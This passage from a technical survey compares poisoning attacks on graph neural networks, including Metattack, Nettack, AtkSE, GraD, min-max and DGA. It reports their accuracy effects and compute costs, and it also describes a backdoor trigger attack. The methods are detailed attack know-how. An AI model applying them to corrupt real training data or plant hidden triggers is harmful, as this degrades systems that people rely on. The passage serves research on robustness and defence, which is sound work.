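On Cora-ML, the first-order attack added only 0.6 points to the error, compared with 7.9 for Meta-Self, and did less damage than DICE's random changes. Doubling the budget to 10% of the edges raised the error only to 17.6%. Keeping the weights up to date is not enough for a global attack if the attacker ignores how retraining will change them.

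A-Meta did much better, although it also leaves out the derivative of the weights, possibly because it measures an edge's effect on the labelled nodes throughout training, including the early stages when the model is still learning from them. In the three-node example, A-Meta-Train would add the damaging edge because it makes the labelled node harder to fit at every step after the first.

The heuristic is less consistent than the full meta-gradient. A-Meta-Both came close to Meta-Self on PolBlogs but had no real effect on Citeseer, while A-Meta-Train did better on Citeseer and worse on PolBlogs. Two tables in the same paper, both for a 5% budget, give different errors for A-Meta-Both on Cora-ML (20.7% and 22.5%), so differences of a point or two between these variants mean little.

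It is less clear whether Metattack needs all 100 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann repeated Meta-Self with only ten. The next table compares the errors of all three victim models, again in per cent and with 5% of the edges changed.

| Network | Victim | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 29.7 | 24.5 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 31.5 | 28.1 |
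| Citeseer | GCN | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 16.8 | 59.0 |

The shorter run did more damage in four rows and less in five. On Cora-ML it raised the GCN's error by 5.2 points more than the longer run did, well beyond the reported uncertainty, while on Citeseer it did 4.7 points less damage.

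According to the paper, using ten steps "can significantly hurt the performance across models and datasets". If this means the attack's performance, the table supports it only for PolBlogs and for the GCN on Citeseer. It may instead mean the victims' performance, which would fit the table better because every victim made more mistakes than on the clean graph. Under either reading, the results do not show that longer runs reliably produce stronger attacks. The worked example suggests that this may be because a more accurate derivative can still be a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole edge.

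### When a first-order gradient is exact

The attacker can safely ignore the change in the weights in one case, when its loss L is exactly the victim's training loss with the sign reversed. The indirect effect is (∂L/∂θ)(dθ*/dA), and ∂L/∂θ is zero at the end of training, so this term disappears however far the weights move. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

Meta-Train uses the training loss on labelled nodes. Without a weight penalty, its indirect term exists only because training stops before reaching the minimum. Meta-Self uses the loss on unlabelled nodes, which training does not minimise, so its indirect term remains even if training converges fully. An attacker who cares about the unlabelled nodes therefore has more to gain from differentiating through training.

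### Alternating between the graph and the weights

Xu and colleagues build an attack around the case of a shared loss. They write poisoning as a min-max problem:

minimise over s, maximise over W: f(s, W).

The vector s records which node pairs the attacker changes, W contains the model's weights, and f is a loss that falls as predictions get worse. The attacker chooses s to lower f, and retraining adjusts W to raise it again. In principle, if the weights were always optimal for the current graph, the gradient of f with respect to s would need no indirect term through W.

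In practice, the attack only approximates that optimum by alternating between the two sides:

1. Give every node pair a number between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly to change it.
2. Take 20 gradient steps on the weights, starting from the weights of the previous round.
3. Take one gradient step on all the numbers in s, with the weights held constant.
4. Shift the numbers by a common amount where necessary and clip them to between 0 and 1, so that their sum stays within the budget.
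5. Repeat these updates, then treat the numbers as probabilities and draw 20 random sets of edge changes. Keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

This method falls between Nettack and Metattack. Like the first-order attack, it updates the weights but does not differentiate through them. It adjusts all the edges together and can reverse earlier choices, whereas Metattack commits to one edge at a time.

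Xu and colleagues compared the min-max attack with attacks on a fixed GCN. These included PGD, which uses the same search without updating the weights, and a greedy version of Meta-Self that also keeps the weights fixed. The table gives the GCN's error rate (%) on Cora with 5% of the edges changed. The PGD and min-max figures are for the versions that use a cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | Original weights | Retrained weights |
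|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – |
| Greedy, fixed weights | 25.2 | – |
| PGD, fixed weights | 28.0 | – |
| Min-max | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 |

Against the original weights, PGD and the greedy attack, which both hold the weights fixed, beat their respective counterparts that allow for retraining, min-max and Meta-Self. Against retrained weights, min-max slightly outperformed Meta-Self on Cora. On Citeseer, min-max reached 37.5%, or 39.6% with a loss based on the margin between classes, compared with 39.7% for Meta-Self. The alternating updates in min-max can thus compete with a full meta-gradient, at least on these two networks.

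The paper reports no retrained results for PGD or the greedy attack, so we can't tell how much the weight updates contribute to min-max's strength. That strength might come mostly from searching over all edges at once. The first-order attack did poorly on Cora-ML, which suggests that retraining can repair much of the damage from a direct-effect attack. However, the first-order attack also used a different search, a linear surrogate and a different version of the network.

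Xu and colleagues also prove that an attacker who sees the final weights can do at least as much damage as one who must choose the graph before training, provided both sides use the same loss and optimisation is perfect. The shared loss matters because a real GCN trains only on the labelled nodes, and lowering the loss there can increase the errors elsewhere. This happened with the Meta-Self graphs, where retraining raised the error.

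### Short runs and first-order gradients in recent work

Researchers still use these approximations for new kinds of graph problems. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) studies backdoor attacks in which the attacker cannot change any labels. The attacker attaches small groups of nodes, called triggers, to part of the training data so that the trained model will assign any node with a trigger to a class of the attacker's choice.

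A small neural network generates the triggers. The attack updates a surrogate GCN for a fixed number of steps on the graph with the current triggers, then updates the trigger generator while treating the surrogate's weights as constants. Against GCN victims on four graphs, the attack succeeded on 96.8% to nearly 100% of the test nodes.

This result is much better than that of the 2019 first-order attack, but the task is also easier. The attacker also attaches a trigger to each test node at prediction time, so every trigger directly affects the prediction it is meant to change. Zhang and colleagues can also adjust the trigger's features continuously, which avoids part of the problem with whole edges.

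Zügner and Günnemann's gradient also has a defensive use. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025) want to stop outsiders from reconstructing a private graph by querying a model trained on it. They build a substitute graph that shares no edges with the original but yields an equally accurate model. Their method starts with no edges and takes one training step from the current weights. It then uses a meta-gradient through that step alone to choose and add the edge that should lower the classification loss most, and repeats this with the updated weights.

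The resulting models lost at most 0.1% of their accuracy, and Fu and colleagues conclude that one step is enough for their purpose. One step may not be enough for a poisoning attack. Fu and colleagues optimize both the graph and the model to lower the classification loss, so later training steps tend to reinforce an edge that looked helpful at first. A poisoning attacker works against the training process, so later steps may undo an effect that appeared after the first.

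## When do the scores pick the wrong edges?

An attacker could choose the wrong edges even if the surrogate behaved exactly like the victim, because the scores used to rank the edges contain errors.

### A derivative used for a whole edge

Let g(a) be the derivative of the attacker's loss L with respect to an edge of weight a. Adding the edge moves a from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by the area under g:

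L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ g(a) da.

A gradient attack uses only g(0) for a missing edge, or g(1) for an existing one, and in effect treats g as constant during the flip. In the three-node example, this assumption gave the most damaging edge the wrong sign. Liu, Luo and colleagues plot g for four edges in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022). The starting value overstates the average over the flip for three of them and understates it for the fourth.

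AtkSE first ranks all node pairs by gradient and keeps the top 64. It then recalculates each candidate's gradient at a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and averages the five values to choose an edge. To save time, it processes 16 candidates together, which adds a small error when two of them share a node.

AtkSE only partly fixes the problem. An edge whose starting gradient has the wrong sign never reaches the shortlist. AtkSE also doesn't retrain the surrogate at the intermediate values, so its second ranking covers only the direct effect. With the weights fixed, the area equals the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. The attacker could compute it exactly with one loss evaluation per candidate, or 64 in total, compared with the 20 gradient calculations AtkSE uses to approximate it.

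This error affects meta-gradients and any closed-form attack that ranks edges by gradient. Nettack avoids it by computing exact scores, and an attack with a ridge surrogate can avoid it by refitting the surrogate for each candidate edge. A meta-gradient attacker would have to repeat the whole training run for each candidate to avoid it.

### Choosing one edge at a time

A greedy search can pick the wrong edges even when its scores are exact. In the six-document example, the greedy search needed four changes at the target t to raise t's score from −2 to above zero, so it would fail if the attacker could make only three.

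| Round | Greedy search | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add t–p | −1.10 | Add t–p | −1.10 |
| 2 | Add t–q | −0.56 | Cut t–a | −0.66 |
| 3 | Cut t–a | −0.08 | Cut t–b | +0.19 |

The greedy search fails although a successful set of three changes exists. In round 2, it adds t–q instead of making the cut because adding t–q scores slightly higher. However, a single cut on the clean graph adds only 0.15 to the score, while cutting the second class-1 neighbour after the first adds 0.85.

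Nettack, Metattack and closed-form edge attacks that search greedily all have this weakness. The exception is label flipping with a linear score, where the flips don't interact.

There is less evidence from real graphs. BinarizedAttack, which can revise its choices, beat a greedy search that used the same ridge formula, but the two also used gradients differently. EpoAtk sometimes skips the edge with the largest gradient and picks from a set of candidates by their actual losses. It lowered a GCN's accuracy less than Meta-Self did on all four networks that Liu and colleagues tested. On Cora, for example, accuracy was 77.0% after EpoAtk and 75.8% after Meta-Self. This is weak evidence about greedy search itself, because EpoAtk uses a different surrogate and was designed for an attacker who can see the victim model.

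### Scores that vary between runs

Metattack gives its surrogate new random weights before choosing each edge. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The averages were about 0.004 and 0.007, and attacking the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single run could rank the first edge higher. Picking the largest of millions of noisy scores makes the problem worse, because it favours edges whose scores happen to be too high.

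Averaging the gradients from several runs would help, but ten runs would take ten times as long. AtkSE instead reuses the scores from earlier rounds:

S_t = g_t + 0.8 S_(t−1),

where g_t is the new gradient and S_t is the score used for ranking. If the noise is independent between rounds and the graph hardly changes, this reduces the noise as much as averaging (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 runs, with no extra training. The drawback is that older gradients describe an earlier version of the graph.

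Tiny changes in the node features also disturb the gradients. On Citeseer, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 made one edge's gradient fluctuate visibly. AtkSE therefore averages the gradient over five copies of the graph with slightly different features.

Liu and colleagues also removed each repair in turn. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a retrained GCN after the attacker changed 5% of the edges, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

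| Network | Meta-Self | AtkSE | Without sampling along the flip | Without earlier scores | Without feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.8 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| Cora-ML | 76.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Citeseer | 60.4 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| PolBlogs | 75.8 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 72.0 |

Each repair improves the attack by 0.3 to 1.5 points. In some rows that is close to the noise, since AtkSE's result on Cora-ML has an uncertainty of one point.

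Variation between runs is mainly a problem for meta-gradients, since the ridge formula has no random start. Training Nettack's linear surrogate is a convex problem, so different starts should give similar scores if training nearly converges.

### Wrong guesses for missing labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, ran Meta-Self with both guessed and true labels to measure how much its wrong guesses weaken the attack. On Cora, using true labels lowered the GCN's accuracy by a further 0.5 points when the attacker changed 5% of the edges, and by at most 2.0 points at any budget up to 20%. On Citeseer, the difference never exceeded 0.7 points.

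Wrong guesses are therefore a minor problem on these networks, as the 2019 experiments also suggested. Li and colleagues attribute this to the guesses being fairly accurate, since linked papers tend to share a class. Wrong guesses could be a bigger problem on graphs where the surrogate classifies poorly.

All three approaches can suffer from this fault if they aim at nodes whose labels the attacker doesn't know.

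### Budget spent on nodes that are already wrong

Even with perfect labels, a loss can direct changes to the wrong nodes. Cross-entropy, −log p, keeps rising as the probability p of a node's original class falls towards zero. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by lowering p further for a node that is already misclassified, without causing a new mistake.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), largely the same team that built AtkSE, examined this problem in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p has size 1/p, so a node's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 10 when p = 0.1 but by only 2.5 when p = 0.4. Their attack, GraD, replaces cross-entropy with p, which removes the 1/p factor.

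The GraD paper describes its objective as treating all nodes equally, but that holds only for changes in p. An edge affects p through the node's class scores, and the derivative of p with respect to the score of its own class is p(1 − p). The weight on that score is therefore 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under GraD.

| Probability p | Weight with cross-entropy | Weight with GraD |
|---|---|---|
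| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In a two-class task, a node with p = 0.2 is already misclassified, while one with p = 0.6 is still classified correctly. Cross-entropy gives the misclassified node twice as much weight, whereas GraD gives more weight to the correctly classified node, which the attacker can still cause the model to misclassify. This matches the team's measurements on Cora and Citeseer, where GraD's gradients were largest for nodes with moderate confidence.

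With 5% of the edges changed, GraD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on Cora, 75.0% on Cora-ML, 55.8% on Citeseer and 69.5% on PolBlogs. These accuracies are 1.2 to 6.3 points lower than those under Meta-Self. On Cora, GraD reduced accuracy slightly more with a 3% budget than Meta-Self did with 5%.

Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, keep the usual loss but weight each node by its margin φ, the score of its assumed class minus the highest score of any other class:

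w = α exp(−βφ²).

The constants α and β differ for correctly and incorrectly classified nodes. On Cora and Citeseer, α is 4.5 for correct nodes and 1 for the rest, so a barely correct node counts 4.5 times as much as a barely wrong one. The next table shows how these weights changed a GCN's accuracy (%) after attacks with a 5% budget. The margin loss, unlike cross-entropy, ignores how badly a node is misclassified.

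| Network | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Margin loss | Weighted margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.6 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 71.5 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 60.8 |
| PolBlogs | 77.2 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 83.2 |

The weights helped greatly on Cora and Citeseer, though with a 10% budget on Citeseer the unweighted margin loss did 1.1 points more damage than the weighted one. On PolBlogs the weights made little difference, and the constants chosen there contradict the idea behind the method, since a node with a margin of −1 gets a weight of 0.90 while one with a margin of +1 gets 0.61. Han and colleagues chose the constants by searching for the strongest attack, an advantage the unweighted versions didn't have.

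The fault is in the loss, so it can affect any global attack, including a closed-form attack that minimises a sum of scores. Nettack attacks one node at a time, so its budget isn't shared between nodes. Once the target changes class, the remaining budget only widens the margin, which may still help the attack survive retraining.

### Changes that cluster around labelled nodes

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* counted where Metattack places its changes on Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget. On average, 177.5 changes involved one labelled and one unlabelled node, 4.5 involved two labelled nodes, and only 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes, even though about 81% of all node pairs are of this last type. AtkSE and GraD showed the same pattern. *Dealing with the Unevenness* also reports that Metattack distributes its changes unevenly.

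The two parts of the meta-gradient explain this pattern. The direct part had a similar total size for all three groups of pairs, but the indirect part was much larger for pairs with at least one labelled node. The indirect part depends on how an edge changes the surrogate's training loss, which is computed only on labelled nodes. An edge that touches a labelled node strongly changes that node's averaged features, while an edge far from every labelled node has no effect on training.

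Two experiments support this account. When the researchers trained the surrogate once and froze it, more changes fell between unlabelled nodes, though the attack became much weaker. When they labelled more nodes, the changes also spread out.

Their repair, Metacon, also uses the unlabelled nodes to train the surrogate. It makes a second version of the graph by randomly dropping edges, then adds a contrastive objective to the usual loss, which rewards the surrogate for giving the same node similar predictions in both versions and different nodes different predictions. A variant called Metacon-D needs less computation because it matches each node's two predictions without comparing all pairs of nodes. It adds penalties that stop the surrogate from giving every node the same prediction.

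The table compares the accuracy (%) of a GCN after attacks with a 5% budget. The last column uses a different additional objective, which trains the surrogate to predict the graph's edges.

| Network | Metattack | Metacon, all pairs | Metacon-D | Edge prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.9 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| Citeseer | 65.9 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| PolBlogs | 76.6 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
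| Cora-ML | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Metacon gains between 0.4 and 2.0 points. Edge prediction also involves the unlabelled nodes but weakens the attack on three of the four networks, so spreading the training loss over more nodes isn't enough. The researchers argue that the additional objective must resemble classification. They prove that the all-pairs contrastive loss is an upper bound on cross-entropy for a linear surrogate with balanced classes and a further condition on the average predictions. This proof gives their argument limited support, because lowering an upper bound on cross-entropy doesn't necessarily lower cross-entropy itself.

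The ridge formula should also concentrate the chosen edges around labelled nodes, since an edge can change the ridge weights only through those nodes' smoothed features. A fixed surrogate's scores don't favour these edges unless its own loss uses the labelled nodes.

### Is the clustering a mistake?

Li and colleagues attribute Metattack's strength to the clustering. They argue that the attack makes the averaged features of training nodes differ from those of test nodes, so that the model learns from unrepresentative examples. A fixed number of changes distorts a small group more than a large one. Suppose every node has four neighbours and the attacker adds 5% more edges. Spread over the whole graph, these give each node 0.2 new neighbours on average. If training nodes make up 10% of the graph and all the new edges are placed between them, each training node gains an average of two new neighbours.

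Li and colleagues prove that this distortion grows as the training set shrinks. Their proof assumes a simplified graph with two classes, equal numbers of neighbours and normally distributed features. It covers the difference between the two groups' features but not the resulting loss of accuracy.

If the clustering were just a fixed bias towards labelled nodes, it should persist when most nodes are labelled. To test this, Li and colleagues varied the training set on Cora with a 10% budget and compared Metattack with PGD, which keeps the weights fixed. The density score below is the share of Metattack's changes that join two test nodes, divided by the share of original edges that do so. A score of 1 means the attack neither favours nor avoids these pairs.

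| Nodes used for training | Clean accuracy (%) | After PGD (%) | After Metattack (%) | Density between test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 87.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 | 0.901 |
| 80% | 88.9 | 88.9 | 80.5 | 3.409 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 93.5 | 79.4 | 8.893 |

Metattack shifts its changes to the test nodes once there are fewer of them than training nodes. PGD, used here with a loss on the training nodes, keeps attacking the training nodes and has almost no effect when the training set is large.

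Li and colleagues also made Metattack's edges between training and test nodes one-way. The attack did more damage than the original when only the training nodes received information through these edges, and much less when only the test nodes did. On Cora, restricting DICE's random changes to the training nodes also made the changes more harmful.

Location doesn't explain everything, however. The next table gives the retrained GCN's accuracy (%) after each of six attacks on Cora, with 10% of the nodes used for training and a 10% budget. Accuracy on the clean graph was 83.6%.

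| Attacker's loss | Meta-gradient | First-order approximation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled nodes | 73.4 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Unlabelled nodes | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

In the first row, all three attacks place at least 98% of their changes on pairs that include a training node, yet the meta-gradient does over six points more damage, so it must be choosing better edges among those pairs. In the second row, the two attacks that ignore how the weights change place about 85% of their changes between test nodes and do little damage.

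In these results, PGD's changes, like those of meta-gradients, cluster around labelled nodes if its loss uses those nodes. This qualifies the finding in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack* that PGD spreads its changes more evenly than meta-gradients do. With a loss on unlabelled nodes, PGD put 74% of its changes between test nodes, and the retrained GCN's accuracy stayed at 83.6%.

With few labels, then, the clustering is mostly an effective way to corrupt training. Metacon's gains suggest that ignoring the remaining pairs slightly weakens the attack.

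### How well do the repairs hold up?

Some of the reported gains shrink or disappear when other researchers repeat the attacks. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack* reran AtkSE and GraD with their released code and published settings. After AtkSE, the GCN's accuracy was 79.5% on Cora and 72.0% on Citeseer, so the attack was weaker than plain Metattack, which lowered accuracy to 76.9% and 65.9%. GraD did about as well as Metattack, at 76.8% and 66.4%.

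The rerun used only the largest connected part of each graph, while the main experiments with GraD and AtkSE used the whole graph. This difference probably doesn't explain GraD's result, because Liu and colleagues also tested GraD on the largest connected parts and reported a lead of 3 to 4 points.

Plain Metattack's results vary between studies. The table shows the GCN's accuracy (%) from three studies, before and after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. All three studies used each graph's largest connected component and trained on 10% of its nodes.

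| Study | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack* | 83.6 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.6 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Han and colleagues | 84.6 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 71.5 |

The three Metattack baselines agree closely on Cora but differ by up to 5.6 points on Citeseer, which is more than most of the repairs gain. Han and colleagues report an 8.9-point improvement on Citeseer over a weak baseline. Their attack would be only 3.3 points ahead of the strongest baseline in the table. Their 9.6-point gain on Cora is more convincing because their baseline there matches the others.

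## What does each approach cost in time and memory?

In all three approaches, scoring every pair of nodes takes the most time and memory in a global attack. A graph with N nodes has about N²/2 pairs, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of scores. This growth is written as O(N²), which leaves out constant factors. The worked figures below include those factors for Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges, 2,879 features and 7 classes, and assume 281 labelled nodes.

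### One target is cheap, a whole graph is not

Nettack trains its surrogate only once. Zügner and colleagues give the running time of the search that follows as

O(Δ × a × (N × h + D)),

where Δ is the budget, a is the number of attacker nodes, h is the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D is the number of features. For each change, an attacker node has up to N possible edges, and scoring one edge means updating up to h entries in the target's row of Â². A feature change takes constant time to score. So does the test on the degree distribution, because an edge changes the degrees of only two nodes.

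In a direct attack, a is 1. If 50 nodes lie within two steps of the target, each change takes about 2,810 × 50 + 2,879 ≈ 143,000 small updates. A target with six neighbours has a budget of eight changes, so the whole attack takes just over a million updates. An influencer attack with five attacker nodes takes about five times as many.

In the global adaptation by Zügner and Günnemann, every node is an attacker node, so each change takes up to N² × h updates. Since h can be as large as N, they give both the time and memory complexity as O(N³).

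Within the three-day limit, the attack finished only on Citeseer even with a 1% budget, and on none of the three networks with a 10% budget. PolBlogs has the fewest nodes (1,222), so the number of nodes alone doesn't explain this. Its nodes average 27 neighbours, compared with fewer than four on Citeseer, so h is much larger. If the limit applied to a single attack, the 80 changes in Cora-ML's 1% budget would have taken more than 54 minutes each on average.

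### What Metattack stores and repeats

Zügner and Günnemann state that Metattack needs O(N² + T|θ|) memory and O(TN²) time per chosen edge, where T is the number of training steps and |θ| is the number of weights.

The N² term in the memory cost comes from the gradient, which has one number for each entry of the adjacency matrix. On Cora-ML, that is 2,810² numbers, or 32 MB at 32 bits each. The T|θ| term comes from storing the training run. A linear surrogate with a single matrix W has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights, so 100 copies take 8 MB. Even with 16 hidden units and momentum, the run would take less than 40 MB, so both terms are small for a modern GPU.

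Time is a bigger problem. A 5% budget allows 399 edge changes on Cora-ML, and at 100 training steps per change, the attacker runs 39,900 steps and backpropagates through all of them. Budgets are usually a percentage of the edges, so a larger graph requires more changes and more work for each one.

The A-Meta heuristic does not store the training run, which reduces memory use to O(N²). It saves little time in theory, because it still computes a gradient for every pair of nodes at every training step.

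### Does a closed form remove the expensive part?

With a ridge surrogate, a greedy attacker solves 399 linear systems instead of running 39,900 training steps, and doesn't have to store a training run. Each time, it still has to smooth the features, invert a matrix and backpropagate to the graph. The table gives the approximate number of multiplications per chosen edge, where E is the number of edges and L is the number of labelled nodes.

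| Operation | Multiplications | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the features, dense Â | 2N²D | 45 billion |
| Smooth the features, skipping zeros in Â | 2(2E + N)D | 0.1 billion |
| Build and invert the matrix with one row per feature | LD² + D³ | 26 billion |
| Build and invert the matrix with one row per labelled node | L²D + L³ | 0.25 billion |
| Backward pass to a dense Â | 3N²D | 68 billion |

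With dense matrices, the ridge formula doesn't clearly require less computation than simulated training. Metattack's linear surrogate can multiply X by W first and then smooth only seven columns, once for the scores and once for the weight gradient at each step. Over 100 steps, it smooths 1,400 columns, about half of the 2,879 that the ridge formula smooths at once.

A careful implementation is much more efficient. Greedy search and BinarizedAttack both evaluate the loss on a 0/1 graph, so the software can skip the zeros in Â, which reduces the smoothing work by a factor of about 420. Zhu and colleagues use a form that inverts a 2,879 × 2,879 matrix, but the other form inverts a 281 × 281 matrix and needs about a hundredth of the work on this split.

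The backward pass is harder to shrink because the attacker must also score absent edges. However, W* has only seven columns, so the gradient with respect to the smoothed features is a product of two thin matrices with 14 columns in total. The attacker can use these matrices to score any pair of nodes with a few dozen multiplications, and can score the pairs in blocks, keeping only the best pair, without storing an N × N matrix.

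The closed form therefore removes the factor T and the need to store the training run, but it still leaves N²/2 pairs to score. Removing a factor of 100 can help a great deal on a small graph, although on a large one the number of pairs is the main limit, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

A formula also makes exact checks practical. For each edge, smoothing the features again and solving the smaller system takes about 0.36 billion multiplications. Testing a shortlist of 64 edges therefore takes about 23 billion, a third of one dense backward pass. Metattack would need 6,400 training steps for the same check.

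Label flipping avoids the problem because an attacker with 281 labelled nodes and seven classes has only 281 × 6 = 1,686 possible single-label changes.

Zhu and colleagues report no running times for their ridge attack. For their attack on OddBall, they found that sparse matrices made the search about ten times faster on ca-GrQc, a collaboration network of 5,242 researchers.

### When the dense matrix no longer fits

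The next table shows how quickly a single dense matrix outgrows a GPU.

| Graph | Nodes | Pairs of nodes | One dense 32-bit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 3.9 million | 32 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 194 million | 1.6 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 14.3 billion | 115 GB |

Almost all of this space goes to pairs of nodes with no edge between them. A list of ogbn-arxiv's 1.16 million edges takes less than 20 MB. The stored training run also takes very little space by comparison. On Pubmed, which has 500 features and three classes, 100 copies of W take 0.6 MB.

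An attack usually holds several dense matrices at once, so it runs out of memory well before a single matrix would fill the GPU. Zügner and Günnemann estimated in 2019 that their attack could handle about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary GPU. Pubmed is about that size, and they report results on it only for A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps. With 5% of the edges changed, A-Meta-Self raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. Against the Column Network, DICE was slightly more effective, with an error of 16.6% compared with 16.4% for A-Meta-Self. These results give little evidence of how the full meta-gradient would perform on a graph of this size.

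*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a gradient attack called FGA needs more than 100 GiB on ogbn-arxiv and runs out of memory. PGD also runs out of memory there. The figure for FGA is consistent with the 115 GB (about 107 GiB) calculated in the table, which is more than the 80 GB on the NVIDIA A100 used in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

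### Scoring fewer pairs

Most node pairs are poor candidates, so an attacker could discard them before computing any gradients. Zügner and Günnemann suggested this but left it to future work.

An attack on a few chosen targets can narrow its search by considering only nodes near them. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) injects nodes into the graph and lets them connect only to nodes within k steps of a target. It also bans edges between the injected nodes, assuming these edges contribute little. SGA, which restricts its calculations to small subgraphs, was one of the most efficient attacks in the targeted comparisons in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*.

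A global attack can't limit its search to node pairs near a target, but it might be able to limit it to pairs near labelled nodes. When few nodes have labels, nearly all of Metattack's changes involve a labelled node. On Cora-ML, about 750,000 pairs, or 19% of the total, include one. Scoring only these pairs would cut the work by a factor of five, but their number would still grow with N² if the share of labelled nodes stayed the same.

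Considering fewer candidate pairs also may not reduce running time proportionally. Zhu and colleagues restricted their OddBall attack on ca-GrQc to pairs that include a target. With ten targets, this left about 52,000 of 13.7 million pairs, but the attack ran only twice as fast and did somewhat less damage. Much of the remaining time probably goes into recomputing OddBall's features, which requires cubing the adjacency matrix.

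Random sampling avoids having to decide in advance which pairs matter. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses it in an attack called PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent). The attack draws a random block of pairs and takes a gradient step on those alone. It then adjusts the values to fit the budget, keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with a new random draw.

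Memory now depends on the size of the block. For a million pairs, one array of 32-bit numbers takes 4 MB instead of 115 GB. But a million is only about one in 14,000 of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv, so the attack needs many rounds to cover even a modest share of the pairs and can miss the best edges.

Block sampling changes how an attack searches over edges but not how it treats the weights. If the weights are fixed, the result is an evasion attack, which retraining may undo. It should also be possible to combine block sampling with unrolled training. A linear surrogate for ogbn-arxiv has 128 × 40 = 5,120 weights, so storing a copy for each of 100 training steps takes 2 MB. Automatic differentiation might also store every node's class scores at each step, which would add about 2.7 GB over the 100 steps.

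The victim model can also increase the memory an attack needs. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification* proposes a defence, GPR-GAE, that tries to clean the graph before classification. An attacker who differentiates through this defence has to store a vector for every edge, including the edges in PR-BCD's current block. PGD was impractical against it even on Citeseer. On ogbn-arxiv, the defence can clean the graph in batches, but the attack can't compute its gradients that way, so the paper tested only attacks prepared against other models.

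### Changing many edges at once

The other way to save time is to stop retraining for each edge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, propose Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA), which adjusts every pair together and chooses whole edges only at the end. (This is a different team from the one behind AtkSE and GraD.)

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph, and give every pair of nodes an adjustable score for how likely it is to have an edge.
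2. Use the scores to sample a sparse graph in which each node draws k edges.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate on this graph, starting from its clean weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss and update all the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 100 to 500 times.
6. Sample Δ edge changes, favouring pairs whose scores have moved furthest in the harmful direction. Repeat the draw and keep the most damaging set.

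The method has two versions. DGA-FOA uses a first-order approximation, while DGA-FDA accounts for how the graph affects the weights over a single fine-tuning step. DGA-FDA avoids second derivatives by computing the training gradient at two nearby sets of weights and taking the difference.

Liu and colleagues timed these attacks and several others on the same 24 GB NVIDIA RTX A5000. The table shows the results for a 5% budget, with time in seconds and memory in GB.

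| Attack | Time, Citeseer | Time, Cora | Time, PolBlogs | Memory, Citeseer | Memory, Cora | Memory, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 114 | 172 | 225 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 18.5 |
| A-Meta-Self | 368 | 692 | 462 | 7.9 | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| GraD | 116 | 176 | 138 | 20.7 | 23.5 | 19.2 |
| DGA-FOA | 14 | 15 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| DGA-FDA | 17 | 24 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

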